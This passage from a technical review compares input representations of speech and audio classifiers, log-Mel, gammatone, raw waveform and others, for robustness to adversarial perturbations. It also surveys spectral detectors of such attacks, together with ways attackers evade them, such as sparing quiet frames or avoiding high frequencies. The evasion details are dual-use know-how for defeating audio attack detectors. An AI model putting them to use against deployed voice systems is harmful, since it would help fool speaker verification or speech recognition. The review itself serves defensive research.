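Liao and colleagues computed every perturbation on the ordinary model and then tested the trained one on the same files. The drop in WER in the PGD row, from 61.06% to 8.69%, therefore shows that perturbations designed for one model mostly failed on another that takes the same kind of input. It doesn't show how the trained model would fare against an attacker who uses the trained model's own gradient, so it doesn't rule out the front end as a source of the vulnerability. The VMI-FGSM row suggests that the protection is partial.

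In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) trained a Polish version of Whisper-medium on perturbations computed from the public model. Its WER was 22.4% against new perturbations from the public model. They then took the role of an attacker who knows the defence, trained a similar model on other data, and used it to compute the perturbations. WER rose to 57.6%, although the attacker had no access to the model under attack. An attacker with full access would probably do at least as well.

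Adversarial training barely weakened the attack through learned features. Audio that the vocoder rebuilt without the aim of misleading Whisper gave a WER of only 6.6%, so the vocoder alone did not explain the attack's success. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked recordings with a WER of only 5.47% and could not tell them from the originals in 86% of pairs.

A likely reason is that adversarial training prepared the models for small additions to the waveform, while a vocoder generates every sample anew. Its output can differ greatly from the original, sample by sample, and still sound almost the same, much like the recording with reversed signs. Liao and colleagues argue that budgets cannot be matched across such different spaces, so they chose the strongest setting of each attack that kept automatic ratings of sound quality above a fixed minimum. For PGD this was a peak of 0.02, and for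 their own attack a change of 10% in the overall size of the learned features. The comparison is reasonable for an attacker who cares about sound quality, but it does not show which attack is stronger at equal distortion.

These results make it hard to attribute most of the vulnerability to the front end. One adversarially trained model, using log-Mel input throughout, had a WER under attack that ranged from 8.69% to 71.26% depending on how the attacker made the perturbation. Network size and architecture also made large differences in the experiments by Olivier and Raj and by Li and colleagues.

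However, these experiments cannot show that the front end is harmless, because none of them compares it with another input under otherwise equal conditions. A network might learn to compensate for a weakness in its features, so adversarial training might partly repair a problem that the logarithm created.

Nafez and colleagues attacked the public versions of several recognisers at an SNR of at least 27 dB and tested the perturbed audio on versions fine-tuned on Polish. WER was 86.7% for Whisper-medium, which takes log-Mel features, and 86.2% for wav2vec2 and 84.0% for MMS, which take the raw waveform. This was not a controlled comparison, because the models also differ in size, training data and architecture. The similarity of the error rates may therefore be partly chance, but taking the raw waveform clearly did not make wav2vec2 and MMS safe.

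## Are other input representations harder to attack?

The fifth premise is that recognisers with other inputs do better under the same attack. The most direct test gave one recogniser design seven different inputs. Log-Mel features did worst under an untargeted attack, and the targeted attack needed a quieter perturbation against them than against any other input. But the targeted test was very small, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether a model that takes the raw waveform is any safer.

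### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can attribute a difference in robustness to the input only if the models share the same training data, network and training procedure. Li and colleagues attacked four networks with the same log-Mel input and found that robustness depended heavily on the network. The networks can't be strictly identical when one model takes a grid and the other a waveform, because the waveform model needs extra layers, which act as a learned front end, to condense 16,000 samples a second into a manageable number of frames.

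The attack also has to be equally strong for every model. It should perturb the waveform within the same budget and compute the perturbation through each model's own front end in the same number of steps. This takes a lot of computing time. On Whisper's medium model, Olivier and Raj needed about 2 minutes per recording for an untargeted attack of 200 steps and about 25 minutes for a targeted attack of 2,000 steps.

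Results are easiest to interpret if researchers fix either the budget or the success rate. If one attack is both louder and more successful than another, it is unclear which model was harder to attack.

### Seven inputs to one recogniser

Shah and Raj come closest to meeting these conditions. For each input representation, they trained a Conformer with 13 million parameters on 960 hours of English audiobooks, using the same published recipe. All inputs with a filterbank had 80 filters, so only the feature computation changed among them. Inputs without a filterbank had more values per frame (about five times as many for the plain logarithmic spectrogram), so those networks needed a larger input layer.

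All the inputs start from the STFT. Several of them imitate parts of hearing that log-Mel features leave out.

Gammatone features replace the triangular Mel filters with filters modelled on the inner ear, and the logarithm with a cube root. Each filter's weights add up to 1.

For each frame, masking features use a hearing model to zero every frequency bin that a louder neighbouring bin would make inaudible, then take the cube root. One version applies gammatone filters before masking.

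Difference-of-gammatone features imitate lateral suppression, in which the response to one frequency weakens when neighbouring frequencies are also present. Each filter is a narrow gammatone filter minus a wider one with the same centre frequency, so its weights are positive in the middle and negative on both sides. The weights of the narrow filter and the wide filter each sum to 1, so the weights of their difference sum to 0.

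In a simplified example, a filter with the weights −0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5 over five bins outputs 4.5 for a sound with energies of 1, 1, 10, 1 and 1. If a perturbation adds 1 to the energy of every bin, the output is still 4.5, whereas the output of a triangular filter with the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 would rise from 5.5 to 6.5. A perturbation that resembles white noise therefore largely cancels out, though not exactly, because the energy of real noise varies from bin to bin. An attacker can also shape a perturbation to avoid the cancellation.

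The seventh input, power-normalised coefficients, was designed for noisy recordings. It suppresses slowly changing background noise and imitates masking over time.

In the untargeted attack, Shah and Raj limited the SNR and measured how far WER rose above its value on clean speech. At every SNR they tried, difference-of-gammatone features had the smallest increase, followed by the plain logarithmic spectrogram. Log-Mel features had the largest. The gammatone, masking and power-normalised inputs had similar increases, well above those of the best two but below that of log-Mel. The comparison excluded MFCCs because their WER on clean speech was already above 8%.

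The targeted attack was the one by Qin and colleagues that hides the perturbation behind louder speech.

| Input to the Conformer | WER on clean speech | SNR of the targeted attack | WER against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Mel | 5.25% | 21.3 dB | 6.62% |
| Gammatone | 4.65% | 15.2 dB | 13.24% |
| Plain logarithmic spectrogram | 4.66% | 15.0 dB | 3.68% |
| Power-normalised | 5.69% | 13.4 dB | 8.09% |
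| Masking | 5.71% | 10.8 dB | 19.12% |
| Gammatone with masking | 5.02% | 10.1 dB | 7.35% |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.27% | 8.6 dB | 0.00% |

The perturbation had about a twelfth of the amplitude of the speech against log-Mel features, but more than a third against difference-of-gammatone features, which is loud enough for anyone to hear. The more robust inputs did not reduce accuracy on clean speech by much, and gammatone features improved it.

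These figures come from only ten recordings, so one or two unusual ones could shift the average SNR noticeably. Every error rate in the last column is a whole multiple of 1/136, so the ten target phrases probably contain 136 words in total. If so, the attack got nine words wrong against log-Mel features and five against the plain spectrogram. The table also reflects one trained model per input, and training the same network twice can produce models that differ somewhat in robustness.

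The comparisons with the gammatone, power-normalised and both masking inputs are still fairly clear, because the perturbation was louder and less successful against them than against log-Mel features. Against the plain spectrogram and the difference of gammatones, it was louder but more successful, so part of the extra loudness may have gone into getting more words right. Shah and Raj also ran the targeted attack on a Branchformer, a related design with 104 million parameters. Against log-Mel features, the attack reached 25.1 dB with a WER of 5.15%. Against difference-of-gammatone features, it reached 13.6 dB with a WER of 11.03%, so it got more words wrong even with almost four times the amplitude.

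The choice of attack probably favours the masking and difference-of-gammatone inputs, because this attack puts its energy into quiet sounds next to loud ones, and both inputs remove those sounds. The untargeted attack doesn't concentrate its energy there, and the masking inputs were only average against it. Difference-of-gammatone features did best in both tests.

### Masked gradients

An attack that follows the gradient can fail even though a quiet perturbation exists, if the gradient doesn't lead to it. This problem, called masked gradients, makes a model look more robust than it is, because a different search method might still find the perturbation.

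The masking features are an obvious candidate for a representation that is harder to attack. In the earlier example, an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz hides a tone at 1,160 Hz that is at least 20 dB weaker. The front end sets the second tone to zero at 59 dB but keeps all of its energy at 61 dB. Below the threshold the gradient is zero, as it is below a hard floor, so the attacker cannot tell from the gradient that a slightly larger change would suddenly have an effect.

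Shah and Raj suspect this is why the targeted attack got the most words wrong against the masking features, although it made a louder perturbation against two other inputs. They warn only about those features, but the same doubt applies to the version with gammatone filters, which has the same threshold.

Attacks on difference-of-gammatone features may also suffer from poor gradients. The filter output can be zero or negative, and the slope of the cube root applied to it is infinite at zero. If the software clips negative outputs instead, the gradient there is zero. Either behaviour could send an attack that takes small steps in the wrong direction. The targeted attack reached every target word on the Conformer, so the gradient was usable, but a poor gradient could have made the perturbation louder than necessary.

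Researchers can check for this by replacing the hard threshold with a smooth curve when they calculate the gradient, much as Carlini and Wagner treated MP3 compression as if it changed nothing. They can also test whether perturbations made for another model do more damage than the direct attack. If they do, the gradient was at fault. Shah and Raj report neither check, so the SNRs for the masking and difference-of-gammatone inputs measure how much perturbation one attack needed, and a better attack might need less.

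### Filters or logarithm?

The plain logarithmic spectrogram has no hard threshold, so masked gradients are less likely to explain its good result. That result is also the most informative about the cause of log-Mel features' weakness, because both inputs use the same logarithm.

The logarithm's sensitivity to quiet cells cannot by itself explain why log-Mel features came last. The plain spectrogram was more robust in both tests, even though it lacks the pooling that protects many quiet bins, such as those between the harmonics of a voice. Suppose two neighbouring bins contain speech components with amplitudes of 0.1 and 0.001, and an attacker adds 0.01 to the weaker one, in phase. In the plain spectrogram, the quiet bin rises by 20.8 dB. The output of a filter that adds the two energies with equal weights rises by only 0.05 dB, because the loud bin dominates the sum.

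The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of the Mel filters from that of the compression, so it can't establish that the filters are responsible. The next table groups the results of targeted attacks on the Conformer by filterbank and compression.

| | Logarithm | Cube root |
|---|---|---|
| Mel filters | 21.3 dB | not tested |
| Gammatone filters | not tested | 15.2 dB |
| No filters | 15.0 dB | 10.8 dB, with masking |

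Removing the Mel filters to leave a plain spectrogram made the adversarial perturbations louder, and so did switching to gammatone filters with a cube root. Testing a model with Mel filters and a cube root would show how much of the improvement with gammatone filters came from the compression. The plain spectrogram's larger input layer could also explain why its perturbations were louder.

If the filters do matter, one reason may be that overlapping frames restrict the attacker less on the small log-Mel grid than on a plain spectrogram. This is a guess that nobody has tested directly.

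Two studies of environmental sounds found different results. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich trained the same convolutional network, ResNet-18, on MFCCs, plain spectrograms and wavelet transforms in *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (2020). A wavelet transform compares the sound with short pulses, stretched for low frequencies and compressed for high ones, so it locates high-pitched events more precisely in time than a fixed window can. Their longer study, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022), added Mel spectrograms.

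They used six attacks and measured how often each fooled the network, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how many gradient calculations it needed. The table shows the most accurate setting of each input on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 city recordings, under an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

| Input | Accuracy | Fooling score | Gradient calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 71.3% | 0.971 | 2,791 |
| Plain spectrogram | 92.2% | 0.967 | 3,342 |
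| Mel spectrogram | 90.2% | 0.930 | 3,521 |
| Wavelet transform | 94.7% | 0.932 | 4,684 |

The attacks almost always succeeded, whatever the input. Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are less robust. Some of their comparisons between settings of one input, such as different sampling rates for MFCCs, fit this conclusion, though the differences are often tiny. The comparison between inputs in the table doesn't fit it, since the wavelet model was the most accurate and among the hardest to fool, while the MFCC model was the least accurate and the easiest to fool.

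Esmaeilpour and colleagues found Mel spectrograms slightly harder to attack than plain spectrograms. Across three datasets, three transform lengths and six attacks, the fooling score was lower for the Mel spectrogram in 52 of 54 comparisons, by about 0.02 on average. Shah and Raj found the opposite, but the results are hard to compare because Esmaeilpour and colleagues altered the spectrogram image rather than the waveform. The altered image doesn't have to correspond to any sound, so any protection from overlapping frames disappears. This could explain the contradiction if that protection is the plain spectrogram's real advantage. But the tasks and networks also differed, and an average gap of 0.02 is too small to be strong evidence.

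### Models that take the waveform

*Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest support for waveform input. It tests attacks on five models that sort recordings into 41 kinds of sound, such as a cello or a telephone. Two were versions of DenseNet, one with log-Mel input and one with raw audio. The other three were different networks with log-Mel input.

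They ran two untargeted attacks on 246 recordings. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function and takes the shortest step towards a different answer. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that makes the network misclassify the recording. Both attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time on every model, so the SNRs are directly comparable.

| Model | Accuracy | SNR, DeepFool | SNR, Carlini-Wagner |
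|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, log-Mel | 89.9% | 55.4 dB | 55.7 dB |
| DenseNet, raw audio | 86.1% | 41.8 dB | 45.6 dB |
| Three other networks, log-Mel | 81–84% | 49.4–52.5 dB | 50.6–52.1 dB |

Fooling the raw-audio DenseNet took 4.8 times the perturbation amplitude needed for the log-Mel DenseNet with DeepFool, and 3.2 times with the other attack. It also took louder perturbations than fooling any of the log-Mel models, including the three that were less accurate on clean sounds. The result is consistent and comes from far more recordings than Shah and Raj's ten, but the four log-Mel models differed from one another by up to 6 dB, nearly half the gap between the two DenseNets.

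Subramanian and colleagues conclude only that raw-audio models "might be more robust". Their caution is sensible because they tested a single raw-audio model, and its first layers necessarily differ from those of its log-Mel counterpart. That model was not robust in practice, since a perturbation with less than a hundredth of the sound's amplitude was enough to change its prediction.

A later, larger comparison suggests the opposite. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Uddin, Farooq and Malik attacked twelve detectors of computer-generated speech, six that take raw audio as input and six that take various kinds of spectrogram. They used the same ranking score as Nielsen and Tan, on which guessing gives 0.5. PGD lowered the raw-audio detectors' average score from 0.75 to 0.09, so they ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. It lowered the spectrogram detectors'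 average from 0.86 to about 0.35.

This result is weaker than it looks. The twelve detectors have different architectures and different accuracy on clean audio, so the groups differ in much more than their input. It is also unclear from the description whether the attack on the spectrogram detectors changed the waveform or the spectrogram. PGD takes many small steps, which normally works better than taking one large step. It did work much better against the raw-audio detectors (an average of 0.09, against 0.35 for the single-step attack), but against the spectrogram detectors the two attacks had about the same average. Their different budgets may explain this, but masked gradients would produce the same pattern, so the spectrogram detectors may have faced a weaker attack.

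Esmaeilpour and colleagues also briefly tested attacks on networks that take raw audio. The attacks reduced performance by only about 30% on average, and multiplying an attacked recording by a small random factor restored the correct answer. The attacks took a lot of computation, however, so they may have been weak because the search stopped early.

### Attacks that cross from one input to another

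An unusual input could partly protect a model from perturbations made for other models. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection* (2022), Deng, Chen and colleagues tested this with four kinds of detector, all at least 99% accurate on average. They altered synthetic speech until one detector accepted it as real, then gave it to the others. Three kinds used a ResNet with MFCCs, linear-frequency coefficients (the same calculation with evenly spaced filters) or a logarithmic spectrogram as input. The fourth, RawNet, took the waveform.

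At least 96% of the attacks that succeeded against one of the three feature-based detectors also fooled the others, but none fooled RawNet, which takes the waveform as input. Perturbations made for RawNet fooled the spectrogram detector 99% of the time, the linear-frequency detector 64% and the MFCC detector 39%. Deng and colleagues recommend waveform input as a good defence against attacks made on features.

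Their own results give a reason for doubt. When they cut the recordings from 64,600 samples to 48,000 and used a RawNet trained for that length, perturbations made for the first RawNet fooled the second only 1% of the time, although both models have the same architecture and take the waveform as input. RawNet's resistance to transferred attacks therefore can't come simply from its different input, because attacks rarely transferred to it from another RawNet either. Perturbations optimised against all four detectors at once still fooled RawNet 61% of the time.

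Subramanian and colleagues saw a similar pattern at much lower rates. Perturbations made for the log-Mel DenseNet fooled the raw-audio DenseNet 0.2% of the time, and those made for the three other log-Mel networks never did. Perturbations made for the raw-audio model fooled the log-Mel models 0.6% to 3% of the time. But both attacks stop at about the smallest perturbation that fools the original model, so their perturbations rarely fool any other model, and the ones made for the raw-audio model were louder.

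The type of feature can also affect how often an attack on one network works on another that takes the same input. The transfer rates that Esmaeilpour and colleagues report between three image networks average 58% for MFCCs, 62% for plain spectrograms and 69% for wavelets. Attacks on the wavelet model were the most likely to transfer, even though that model took the most effort to attack directly.

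Recent attacks on speech recognisers transfer from log-Mel models to waveform models. Liao and colleagues made adversarial speech on Whisper-small and tested it on HuBERT and wav2vec2, which both take the waveform. Their attack through learned features raised WER on both models by more than the waveform attacks they compared it with. The learned features came from a self-supervised speech model, trained on recordings without transcripts. HuBERT and wav2vec2 are also self-supervised, so the attack may suit them unusually well, but their waveform input did not block it.

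### Why resistance to ordinary distortion is different

The strongest evidence in favour of filterbank features comes from an experiment without an attack. In *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* (2026), Topbas, Madikeri and colleagues compared three pairs of speaker verification models. In each pair, one model took the waveform and the other took Mel filterbank features.

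Three distortions altered the recordings severely but left the speech intelligible. The harshest replaced every sample with +1 or −1 according to its sign, which kept only the times at which the waveform crosses zero. One milder distortion restored the slow rise and fall in loudness, and the other restored the detailed shape of the waveform between crossings. The metric was the equal error rate, which is a system's error rate when it wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers, and is 50% for guessing.

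The two most closely matched models are convolutional networks with just over 6 million parameters each, trained on the same data for the same number of rounds. Under the harshest distortion, the filterbank model's equal error rate rose from 1.1% to 17.1% and the waveform model's from 2.9% to 29.7%. Because the filterbank model started with a lower error rate, Topbas and colleagues also calculated each model's increase as a share of the gap between its starting rate and the 50% expected from guessing. The increase was 33% of that gap for the filterbank model and 57% for the waveform model.

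The filterbank model lost less in all nine comparisons (three pairs and three distortions), and in eight of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Differences in pretraining do not easily explain this pattern, because in the transformer pair the filterbank model did better even though it had learned from about 1,000 hours of audio and the waveform model from 94,000. The conformer pair is less convincing because the filterbank model had 4.5 million hours and the waveform model 960. The matched pair also differs in frame rate, since the waveform network computes frames half as often as the filterbank network.

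Topbas and colleagues attribute the advantage to the detail that the Mel features discard, which means that much of what the distortion changes never reaches the network. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't apply to adversarial attacks, because an attacker searches for the change the model handles worst instead of using a distortion fixed in advance.

A model can withstand one kind of distortion better than another model does and still be easier to attack. Suppose the outputs of two models depend on two properties of the sound. A unit change in the first property moves model A's output by 0.1, and a unit change in the second moves it by 10. Either change moves model B's output by 3. A distortion that affects only the first property therefore moves B's output 30 times as far as A's. But an attacker who can divide one unit of change freely between the two properties can move A's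 output by 10 and B's by only about 4.2 (the square root of 3² + 3²). Log-Mel features could resemble model A, since they ignore phase almost completely but respond strongly to small changes in a quiet band.

Such reversals also appear in measured results. Shah and Raj tested their models on many ordinary noises and distortions and recorded the rise in WER in percentage points.

| Model and training data | Log-Mel | Difference of gammatones |
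|---|---|---|
| Conformer, English audiobooks | 23.7 | 21.0 |
| Branchformer, English audiobooks | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| Branchformer, English talks | 28.9 | 30.7 |
| Branchformer, Spanish audiobooks | 25.6 | 28.4 |

Log-Mel features did better in three of the four rows, although the difference-of-gammatone features were much more robust under attack.

The collection of noises comes from *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), which compares published recognisers and finds a larger reversal. Whisper, Canary and Parakeet, which take log-Mel features, performed best under ordinary distortions. The wav2vec models, which take the waveform, were mediocre under those distortions but more robust than the log-Mel models to perturbations computed for a particular recording. The trend was much the same for the Spanish models.

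This result is stronger evidence for the fifth premise than the results of Topbas and colleagues are against it, because it measures resistance to actual attacks. But these recognisers also differ in training data, size and how they produce text, and the result depends partly on the recordings. Most wav2vec models resisted attacks better on recorded talks than on audiobooks, while Whisper and Canary resisted them better on audiobooks. Waveform recognisers also showed no clear advantage against the transferred attacks by Nafez and colleagues.

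## Detecting attacks from traces in the spectrum

A perturbation that spreads evenly over time and frequency is easiest to find where speech is weak, in pauses and at high frequencies. Simple detectors that measure these regions catch almost every ordinary attack on clean recordings. But background noise hides these traces, and attackers who know which regions a detector uses can often keep their perturbation out of them.

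### Where a perturbation stands out

The even spread comes largely from the way attackers limit loudness. FAKEBOB estimates the gradient and keeps only its sign, so each step moves every sample up or down by the same amount. It then cuts back any sample that has moved beyond a limit, such as 0.002. The limit is the same in a vowel and in a pause, so the perturbation is about equally loud in both. The signs probably also change irregularly from sample to sample, which would explain why the energy covers all frequencies.

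Other attacks with a peak limit leave the same pattern. *FIRM* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) plots the difference between an original and an attacked recording, which resembles ambient noise spread almost evenly over time and frequency. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) describes Carlini and Wagner's attack in similar terms. In *FIRM*'s plots, a perturbation from an attack that exploits masking instead follows the shape of the speech, although it still has substantial energy at high frequencies.

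Speech is much less even. During the pause in Chen's example recording, the attack raised the energy between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz from 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻³, or by about 29 dB. *NCCR* (2025) still describes the same contrast as the basis for detection.

### Measuring the quietest high-frequency frame

Chen built a detector called MEH-FEST on this contrast. It needs no trained network and works in four steps.

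1. Compute the STFT with the usual window and hop and a 512-point transform.
2. In each frame, add up the squared magnitudes of the 33 bins from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz.
3. Take the smallest of these sums over all frames, and call it E.
4. Flag the recording if E exceeds a threshold D, which is the mean of E over trusted recordings plus three standard deviations.

Taking the minimum usually picks out a pause, so the method doesn't need a separate program to find one. E was 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the example recording, but no frame in the attacked version fell below 1.9 × 10⁻³.

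The threshold corresponds to a particular strength of noise. At about 150σ² per bin, white noise with standard deviation σ adds about 4,900σ² to the 33 bins together. Some frames fall below this average by chance, and in a five-second recording the quietest of 492 frames has an expected energy of about 2,057σ², according to Chen's simulation. When he added white noise to 600 recordings, the average measurement matched this prediction. His trusted recordings gave a threshold of 1.52 × 10⁻⁴, so noise reaches it at

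σ = √(1.52 × 10⁻⁴ / 2,057) ≈ 0.00027.

FAKEBOB's noise with a limit of 0.002 has a σ of about 0.00155, nearly six times as much.

The detector's threshold was set using 480 of the 600 original recordings, and the detector raised no false alarms on the other 120. On one type of speaker verification system, it missed one of 1,872 attacked recordings, with perturbation limits from 0.0005 to 0.005. That recording had failed to fool the system. On a second type, the detector caught every attack at a limit of 0.002. Detection took 3.4 milliseconds per recording.

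The test produced no false alarms, but other clean recordings could still cause them. The highest E among the clean test recordings was 1.51 × 10⁻⁴, just under the threshold, and the recordings came from only nine speakers. A very faint, steady white hiss with a standard deviation of 0.0003 would give an E of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and set off the alarm. Some of the test recordings had audible background noise, but evidently not enough between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz in their quietest frames to do so. Chen left tests with sound played through the air for later work.

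### Attackers who know the statistic

Chen also tested two ways to evade the detector. One is to lower the perturbation limit until the noise falls below the threshold, but this makes the attack weaker and slower to compute.

| Perturbation limit | Attack success | Computing time | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 90.24% | 31 hours | none |
| 0.0005 | 61.47% | 99 hours | one |
| 0.00025 | 42.06% | 144 hours | 93.16% |

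So the detector hinders this attacker. At the lowest limit it misses nearly every attempt, but more than half of the attempts fail to fool the verification system.

The other method takes less work. The attacker finds the frame with the least high-frequency energy in the original recording and leaves those 32 milliseconds untouched. E then keeps its original value and the detector misses the attack, which still succeeds 90.66% of the time. A defender can respond by using the second-lowest energy, the attacker can then leave two frames untouched, and so on. In the next table, the defender always uses the frame with the next-lowest energy after those the attacker left untouched.

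| Stretches spared | Attack success | False alarms / missed attacks, usual threshold | False alarms / missed attacks, threshold set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.03% | 1.67% / 0% | – |
| 20 | 86.81% | 2.5% / 60.26% | 5.83% / 0.43% |
| 30 | 85.37% | 0% / 100% | 15.83% / 17.52% |
| 50 | 76.86% | 5.83% / 100% | 34.17% / 32.48% |

The usual threshold fails at 20 or more stretches, probably because many short recordings have no further pauses to examine, so values vary widely even among the trusted recordings. Setting the threshold by hand helps, but at 50 stretches the detector still gets about a third of the recordings wrong. These figures also favour the defender, who in practice would have to guess how many stretches the attacker spared.

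Chen did not test an attacker who keeps the perturbation below 7,000 Hz. The detector ignores everything below that frequency, and the band above it holds only about an eighth of a white perturbation's energy. Removing that energy would weaken the perturbation by 0.6 dB. The attacker might need a few more steps to compensate, but this seems a much smaller disadvantage than cutting the limit to an eighth.

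### Filters that are narrow at high frequencies

A detector can also learn the traces from examples, and then the resolution of its input at high frequencies matters. Nielsen and Tan compared several filterbanks for this purpose, including an inverse Mel filterbank, which reverses the order of the Mel filters so that the narrow ones cover the high frequencies.

The difference is large with the 20 filters they used. The highest Mel filter is about 1,900 Hz wide, running from about 6,100 to 8,000 Hz, while the highest inverse filter is about 190 Hz wide. Five Mel filters are centred above 4,000 Hz, compared with 15 inverse filters. The remaining steps are the same as for MFCCs.

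For the white-box data, Nielsen and Tan used Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. For the black-box data, they used an attack that searches for a perturbation by trial and selection, without gradients, against a network that recognises single keywords. They cut all recordings into 512-millisecond blocks and trained a small convolutional network to separate attacked blocks from clean ones. The table gives ranking scores, where guessing scores 0.5.

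| Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | Mel | Evenly spaced | Inverse Mel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| Black-box | Black-box | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| White-box | Black-box | 0.576 | 0.692 | 0.946 |
| Black-box | White-box | 0.527 | 0.625 | 0.672 |

When the detector had seen the same kind of attack in training, all three filterbanks did well, and the inverse filters did slightly better. The clearest difference is in the third row, where a detector trained on white-box attacks was close to guessing on black-box ones with Mel filters but nearly as good as before with inverse filters. Inverse filters did not give the same good result when the detector was trained on black-box attacks and tested on white-box ones (last row). Nielsen and Tan suggest that the black-box perturbations are more audible and so easier to detect. The two datasets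 also contain different kinds of recordings, which may account for some of the drop in performance.

The inverse filters helped most on speech, where the traces were fainter, raising the score from the Mel-based detector's 0.833 to 0.944. On pauses, they raised it from 0.970 to 0.993. A detector trained only on speech still scored 0.987 on pauses with inverse filters, while one trained only on pauses scored 0.823 on speech. A detector trained on speech probably learns to find subtler traces, which are then easy to find in pauses.

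A detector with a high ranking score can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Attacks would presumably be rare in practice, so even a few false alarms per hundred recordings would outnumber the correct ones. Suppose one recording in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector has 99% recall, meaning it catches 99% of attacks, but wrongly flags 1% of clean recordings. Among 100,000 recordings, it flags 99 attacks and 999 clean recordings, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is only about 9%.

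### Noise fills the same gaps

Background noise masks the quiet regions where an attack is visible. Nielsen and Tan mixed the white-box recordings with six kinds of noise and trained a separate detector for each kind and level, so each detector was tested on the same noise conditions it was trained on. Here the SNR compares the speech with the background noise, not with the perturbation.

| Background noise | SNR | Mel | Inverse Mel |
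|---|---|---|---|
| Babble of voices | 20 dB | 0.867 | 0.953 |
| Babble of voices | 0 dB | 0.533 | 0.654 |
| Inside a bus | 20 dB | 0.933 | 0.986 |
| Inside a bus | 0 dB | 0.764 | 0.807 |
| Kitchen | 20 dB | 0.858 | 0.791 |
| Kitchen | 0 dB | 0.541 | 0.511 |

Even kitchen noise with a tenth of the amplitude of the speech reversed the ranking of the two filterbanks. Nielsen and Tan attribute this to the noise's flat spectrum, which also fills the high frequencies. Babble has much less energy there, so the inverse filters kept their advantage.

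The advantage also disappeared when the detector was trained only on clean recordings. It scored 0.719 with inverse filters and 0.732 with Mel filters, averaged over all noise types and levels. A defender therefore needs training data with noise similar to that in which the system will operate.

Some of the missed attacks may have been harmless. Carlini and Wagner found that weak random noise could remove the attacker's phrase, so a perturbation that background noise hides from the detector may no longer fool the recogniser. Nielsen and Tan did not check which noisy recordings still produced the attacker's text, so their scores do not distinguish attacks that still worked from those that failed.

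### What the recogniser's own features show

These results suggest that log-Mel features are a poor choice for detection because they are coarse at the frequencies where the traces are clearest. The 80-filter grid has only three filter centres above 7,000 Hz, although that band makes up an eighth of the frequency range. To get more detail there, a detector has to compute its own features from the waveform, which takes little computation. A detector on a server can't do this if the phone sends only log-Mel features.

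A log-Mel grid would still be good enough to reveal a perturbation that fills a pause with noise, despite its coarse filters. Chen's statistic adds 33 bins into one number, so it does not use fine resolution, and the top few log-Mel cells contain roughly the same information. Whisper's limit of 80 dB below the loudest cell would not remove that information either. In the earlier example, the limit hid noise with a standard deviation below 0.000085, while Chen's threshold corresponds to 0.00027. The inverse filters are more useful for traces that barely raise the total energy but change how it varies within the band.

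### Checks on the earlier stages

A recording passes through several stages before it reaches the network, and each stage leaves regularities in the data. Travers and colleagues point out that an attacker who inserts a perturbation at a late stage is likely to break the regularities of the earlier ones. A defender can check for these breaks without knowing how the attack affects the network.

An attack made directly on a full spectrogram breaks its conjugate symmetry. Travers and colleagues' simplest check tests for this symmetry with one line of code, and it detected every such attack they tried.

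An attacker can evade the check by forcing each mirrored pair of cells to stay equal. This restriction roughly doubled the perturbation needed for the same loss of accuracy. Travers and colleagues also put the increase in computation at more than a hundredfold, because they compared an unrestricted attack that takes a single step with a restricted one that takes 100. However, 100 steps are normal for an attack of this kind, and Olivier and Raj used 200 against Whisper. The check also fails against an attack on the waveform, because such an attack preserves the symmetry.

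A defender can also check for sound just below the Nyquist frequency, which is half the sampling rate. The converter has to filter out all frequencies above it before sampling, and practical filters cut off somewhat earlier, so a recording sampled at 16 kHz often has very little sound above about 7,000 Hz. A perturbation between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz would then look suspicious, and the defender can either raise an alarm or remove that band.

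Travers and colleagues tested whether removing high frequencies counters the black-box attack from *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, which puts its perturbation there because people hear high frequencies less well. They adapted the attack to fool a network that identifies speakers and ran it on 150 recordings. After 1,000 rounds of the attack, the network's accuracy was 31.3% without a filter, 79.3% with a low-pass filter at 7,000 Hz, and 92% with one at 6,500 Hz.

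Lowering the cut-off improved the results, which suggests that the higher cut-off let part of the perturbation through. But the attacker in this test did not know about the filter. An attacker who did could move the perturbation to lower frequencies, where listeners would notice it more easily.

In a telephone call, the value of a high-frequency check depends on whether the attacker can alter the audio before or after the codec, which compresses speech for transmission. G.722, a codec for higher-quality calls, carries frequencies from 50 to 7,000 Hz, and narrowband codecs such as G.729, which work with 8,000 samples a second, carry only 300 to 3,400 Hz. If someone plays an attacked recording into a call, the codec removes the perturbation's energy above its upper limit. Chen's detector would then have nothing to measure, even if the rest of the perturbation still worked. If the attacker alters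 the recording after the codec, the perturbation would fill a band that should be empty and be easier to find than in Chen's tests.

Some attacks leave gaps in the spectrum. The Kenansville attack, for example, misleads recognisers by deleting parts that people would hardly notice were gone. Travers and colleagues opened one of its sample recordings in an ordinary audio editor and could see the gaps, along with patches of unusually strong high frequencies. They regard the patches as supporting evidence when there are other grounds for suspicion, not as proof of an attack.

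Abdullah and colleagues' hidden commands may call for a different check. If the attacker covers a command with noise that the system's low-pass filter removes, a defender could turn the filtered spectrogram back into sound and listen to it. The command should be audible without the noise. Travers and colleagues proposed this check but did not test it.

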